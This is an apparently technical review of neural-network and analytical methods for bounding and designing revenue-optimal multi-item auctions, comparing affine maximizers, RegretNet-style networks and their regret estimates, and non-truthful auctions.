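Jiang and colleagues first round all values up to a grid. They attach a multiplier λᵢ(v′ᵢ, vᵢ) to the condition that a bidder i with true valuation v′ᵢ cannot gain by reporting vᵢ. The multipliers can differ for every combination of the other bids. They give bidder i a virtual value for item j:

Φᵢⱼ(v) = vᵢⱼ − (1/f(v)) Σ λᵢ(v′ᵢ, vᵢ)(v′ᵢⱼ − vᵢⱼ).

Here f(v) is the probability of the bids v, and the sum runs over bidder i's possible valuations v′ᵢ. As in Myerson's formula, the second term adjusts for bidders who could otherwise pretend to have the valuation vᵢ. The upper bound is the average total virtual value over all bids when each item goes to the bidder with the highest virtual value, or to nobody if all are negative.

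The bound is valid only if the multipliers form a flow in which the amount leaving each valuation equals that valuation's probability plus the amount arriving from other valuations.

For example, suppose a single buyer values an item at 1 or 2 with equal probability. The most a truthful seller can earn is 1, by charging either 1 or 2. Let λ be the multiplier on the condition that stops a buyer with value 2 from claiming a value of 1. The virtual values are then 2 for the high value and 1 − 2λ for the low one. For λ between 0 and 0.5, the bound is

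½ × 2 + ½ × (1 − 2λ) = 1.5 − λ.

At λ = 0, which ignores the buyer's incentive to lie, the bound is valid but loose at 1.5, the buyer's average value. At λ = 0.3 it is still valid and falls to 1.2. At λ = 0.5 it is tight, equal to the true optimum of 1.

With two bidders and two items, there are too many multipliers to store separately, so Jiang and colleagues train a neural network that takes the rival's bids and divides the flow out of each valuation among the other valuations and an exit. A small share always goes to the exit, so solving a system of linear equations gives multipliers that balance. Poor training can make the bound higher than necessary, but the bound remains valid.

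Rounding values up to the grid raises the bound. For uniform priors, Jiang and colleagues prove that they can correct for this by reducing each virtual value by the amount that rounding added to the original value. The table shows the results for two bidders and two items.

| Levels per item | Exact optimum on the grid | Learned bound on the grid | Bound for U[0,1] values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.228 | 1.228 | 1.042 |
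| 10 | 1.021 | 1.023 | 0.944 |
| 25 | too large to compute | 0.943 | 0.912 |
| 50 | too large to compute | 0.908 | 0.892 |

The true optimum is probably below 0.892, since the bound was still falling when the grid went from 25 to 50 levels. For one bidder and two U[0,1] items, where the optimum is known to be 0.549, the same method gives 0.558 with 50 levels, which is 1.6% too high, and 0.552 with 200 levels. If the two-bidder bound is also 1.6% too high, the best truthful auction earns about 0.878 and the affine restriction costs less than 1%.

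For three bidders and two items, running a separate Myerson auction for each item earns 1.063, and the upper bound on revenue is 1.120. The separate auctions together form an AMA, so the affine restriction costs at most 5.1% of revenue in this setting.

Jiang and colleagues also tested a prior in which each value v has density 2 − 2v. Their upper bounds on revenue, 0.588 for two bidders and 0.760 for three, hold only when values are rounded to the grid. A bound for the original, unrounded prior would need a further correction, which is large on coarse grids.

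### When values are higher

Okada and Mikami also use virtual values to bound revenue, but derive theirs by hand. For values uniform on [c, c+1] with c at least 91/15, their bound equals the revenue of an AMA, so the affine restriction costs no revenue.

They do not claim that 91/15 is the lowest possible threshold. The same auction might be optimal for c as low as 1.25. Below that, the reserve price starts to affect when the auction splits the items, and the proof would have to cover different menus.

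The theorem is only weak evidence that an AMA is optimal for U[0,1] values, because it covers cases in which keeping items unsold hardly affects revenue. By Okada and Mikami's formula, adding the reserve price raises revenue by only about 0.00005 at c = 91/15 and by 0.0034 at c = 1.25. For U[0,1] values, the best auction that must sell both items earns 0.786, so being able to keep items adds at least 0.085. Revenue therefore depends much more on which items are kept, and at which bids, and a non-affine auction might earn more by keeping items under a different rule.

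### How much better training recovers

The affine restriction explains less than half of the revenue gap between AMenuNet and GemNet. Jiang and colleagues contrast the two networks' allocations and describe AMenuNet as limited to affine maximizers. AMenuNet earns 0.013 less than GemNet, but the mixed bundling auction, which is also an affine maximizer, earns 0.008 more than AMenuNet. The restriction can therefore account for at most 0.005 of the gap.

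The length of the list cannot explain AMenuNet's shortfall either. Two bidders and two items allow only nine deterministic allocations, and the mixed bundling auction needs no others. Training must have missed better allocations, weights or boosts. The lottery AMA came closer. When Curry and colleagues retrained it from only its "winning" starting values, it earned 0.870 on average.

The Neural Affine Maximizer (NAM), which uses a boost function instead of a list, might close the rest of the gap. Ma reports a gain of 2.4% over the best known deterministic truthful auctions, but the abstract doesn't give NAM's absolute revenue, the prior, or the auctions used for comparison. The table shows what NAM would earn if the prior is U[0,1].

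| Baseline | Baseline revenue | NAM revenue, if 2.4% higher |
|---|---|---|
| Separate Myerson auctions | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| Deterministic AMA from earlier searches | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| Mixed bundling with reserve prices | 0.871 | 0.892 |

If the baseline earned more than about 0.855, then NAM beat GemNet, and earlier AMAs fell short of GemNet only because they were poorly trained. In that case, the best AMA would also use lotteries, even though the lottery AMA converged to a deterministic auction for this prior.

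The last row would put NAM exactly at the upper bound, so its baseline was probably weaker or its prior different. Okada and Mikami (November 2026) compare the upper bound with GemNet's 0.876 and the mixed bundling auction's 0.871, and do not mention a higher truthful revenue. Ma has published NAM's code, so running it on U[0,1] values could show whether NAM reaches the bound.

### Small regret can hide a large gain in revenue

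RegretNet's revenue of 0.908 is at least 0.016 more than any truthful auction can earn, yet Jiang and colleagues found its average regret to be only 0.001. Revenue can rise by much more than regret because a bidder loses little utility by taking a slightly worse option, even one with a noticeably higher price.

Suppose again that a bidder can buy any probability a of getting an item for a²/2. A bidder with value 0.6 does best to buy a 60% chance for 0.18. If the auction instead gives every bidder a chance four percentage points higher than they would choose, this bidder gets a 64% chance and pays 0.2048. The seller collects 0.0248 more, and the bidder's utility falls from 0.18 to 0.1792. The bidder could get back the 60% chance by bidding 0.56, so the regret is 0.0008, and the extra revenue is 31 times that.

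Dütting and colleagues' own figure for RegretNet, 0.878, is below the upper bound, so a truthful auction might be able to earn that much. But it is only 0.007 higher than the mixed bundling auction's revenue. A small amount of regret could easily explain that difference, so it is not evidence that the affine restriction reduces revenue.

The revenue of 0.908 may be RegretFormer's rather than RegretNet's. A public leaderboard lists that figure for RegretFormer, a later network from *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* by Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues. RegretFormer uses attention layers, the main component of transformers. If the leaderboard is right, the two RegretNet rows in the first table describe two different networks.

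### Regret is often larger than reported

Researchers can also underestimate regret, because their step-by-step search for the most profitable false bid can stop at a poor local optimum.

*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers start this search from as few as one bid or as many as 1,000. The paper tests trained networks with one another's search settings, using three bidders and ten items. RegretFormer's regret was 0.005 with its own settings but 0.144 with those of ALGnet, a relative of RegretNet in which a second network learns to find profitable lies. RegretNet's regret fell from 0.0016 with its own settings to 0.0004 with ALGnet's.

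You et al. prove a lower bound that is much easier to compute. A bidder's regret is at least the most they could gain by lying about a single item, because they are free to lie that way. With ten items and ten possible bids per item, a full search covers 10 billion combinations per bidder, while checking one item at a time covers only 100 bids.

The best lie may involve several items at once, so You et al. start a further search from the best lie for each item alone and from all these lies combined. They can also start from random bids and from slightly altered versions of the combined lie and the honest bid. For ALGnet with five bidders and ten items, this search found a regret of 0.0053 in 1.2 hours. An intensive search from random bids took 217 hours to find almost the same regret, and the original estimate was less than half as large.

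| Bidders and items | Method | Revenue | Reported regret | Regret found by You and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 10 | RegretNet | 5.54 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| 3 and 10 | ALGnet | 5.55 | 0.0016 | 0.0047 |
| 3 and 10 | RegretFormer | 6.18 | 0.0052 | 0.3658 |
| 5 and 10 | RegretNet | 6.76 | 0.0047 | 0.0053 |
| 5 and 10 | ALGnet | 6.74 | 0.0025 | 0.0052 |

RegretNet's reported regret is about right, so the correction leaves earlier comparisons with RegretNet largely unchanged. RegretFormer's regret is about 70 times the reported figure. If the reported figure is an average per bidder, a bidder could gain 0.37 by lying in an auction where each pays 2.06 on average. RegretFormer's revenue of 6.18 assumes that bidders bid honestly, which they would have little reason to do.

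With three bidders and ten items, the best trained VVCA is exactly truthful and earned 5.82, more than RegretNet or ALGnet. Only RegretFormer's figure is higher, and it is unreliable. The results from these approximately truthful networks are therefore not good evidence that the affine form reduces revenue in auctions of this size.

The comparison also adds to the doubts about GemNet's result for three bidders and five items. Running that auction on two groups of five items would earn 6.25, even more than RegretFormer earns with its large regret.

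The usual search seems to work well in small auctions. With two bidders and two items, ALGnet's reported regret was 0.00071, and You and colleagues computed a true value of 0.00072. The regret estimates for the two-item test case may therefore be accurate, but even then they do not show how much of the revenue depends on that regret.

### Auctions that expect dishonest bids

A seller can also give up truthfulness openly and predict how bidders will respond. In *First-Order Bilevel Optimization for Non-truthful Auction Design*, Ho, Niu and colleagues (2026) train neural networks to choose allocations in auctions where winners pay what they bid. For each candidate auction, their method looks for an equilibrium, a set of bidding strategies from which no bidder gains by deviating alone. It then adjusts the auction to raise revenue at that equilibrium.

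The difficult step is working out how a change in the auction shifts the equilibrium. An exact calculation needs second derivatives of the bidders' utilities, which take a lot of computation. In the simplest version of their method, Ho and colleagues give the seller's revenue a small weight in the bidders' goals, find the new equilibrium, and use the difference between the two equilibria to estimate the effect. This works if the bidders influence one another symmetrically. For other cases, Ho and colleagues construct a different auxiliary game that corrects the estimate.

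The resulting auctions earn revenue close to that of truthful baselines, so there is no sign that GemNet or AMAs lose much by requiring honest bids to be optimal. Theory predicts this for a single item and independent values, because no auction, including a pay-your-bid auction, can earn more at equilibrium than Myerson's optimal auction.

With several items, a pay-your-bid auction might earn more. The upper bound of 0.892 does not apply to it, because each bidder's strategy only has to be best on average against the rivals they expect. In Yao's two-level example, this weaker requirement raised the optimal revenue by 2%. Okada and Mikami leave open whether it would also raise revenue in the case they solved.

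Ho and colleagues also point out that the revelation principle does not apply if bidders' values limit what they can bid. A seller who considers only truthful auctions might then miss a better one.

Their revenue figures depend on bidders reaching the predicted equilibrium. The theoretical guarantees assume only one equilibrium, but auctions designed by neural networks can have several. Training follows one equilibrium as the auction changes, and if real bidders settle on another, the seller may earn less than predicted.
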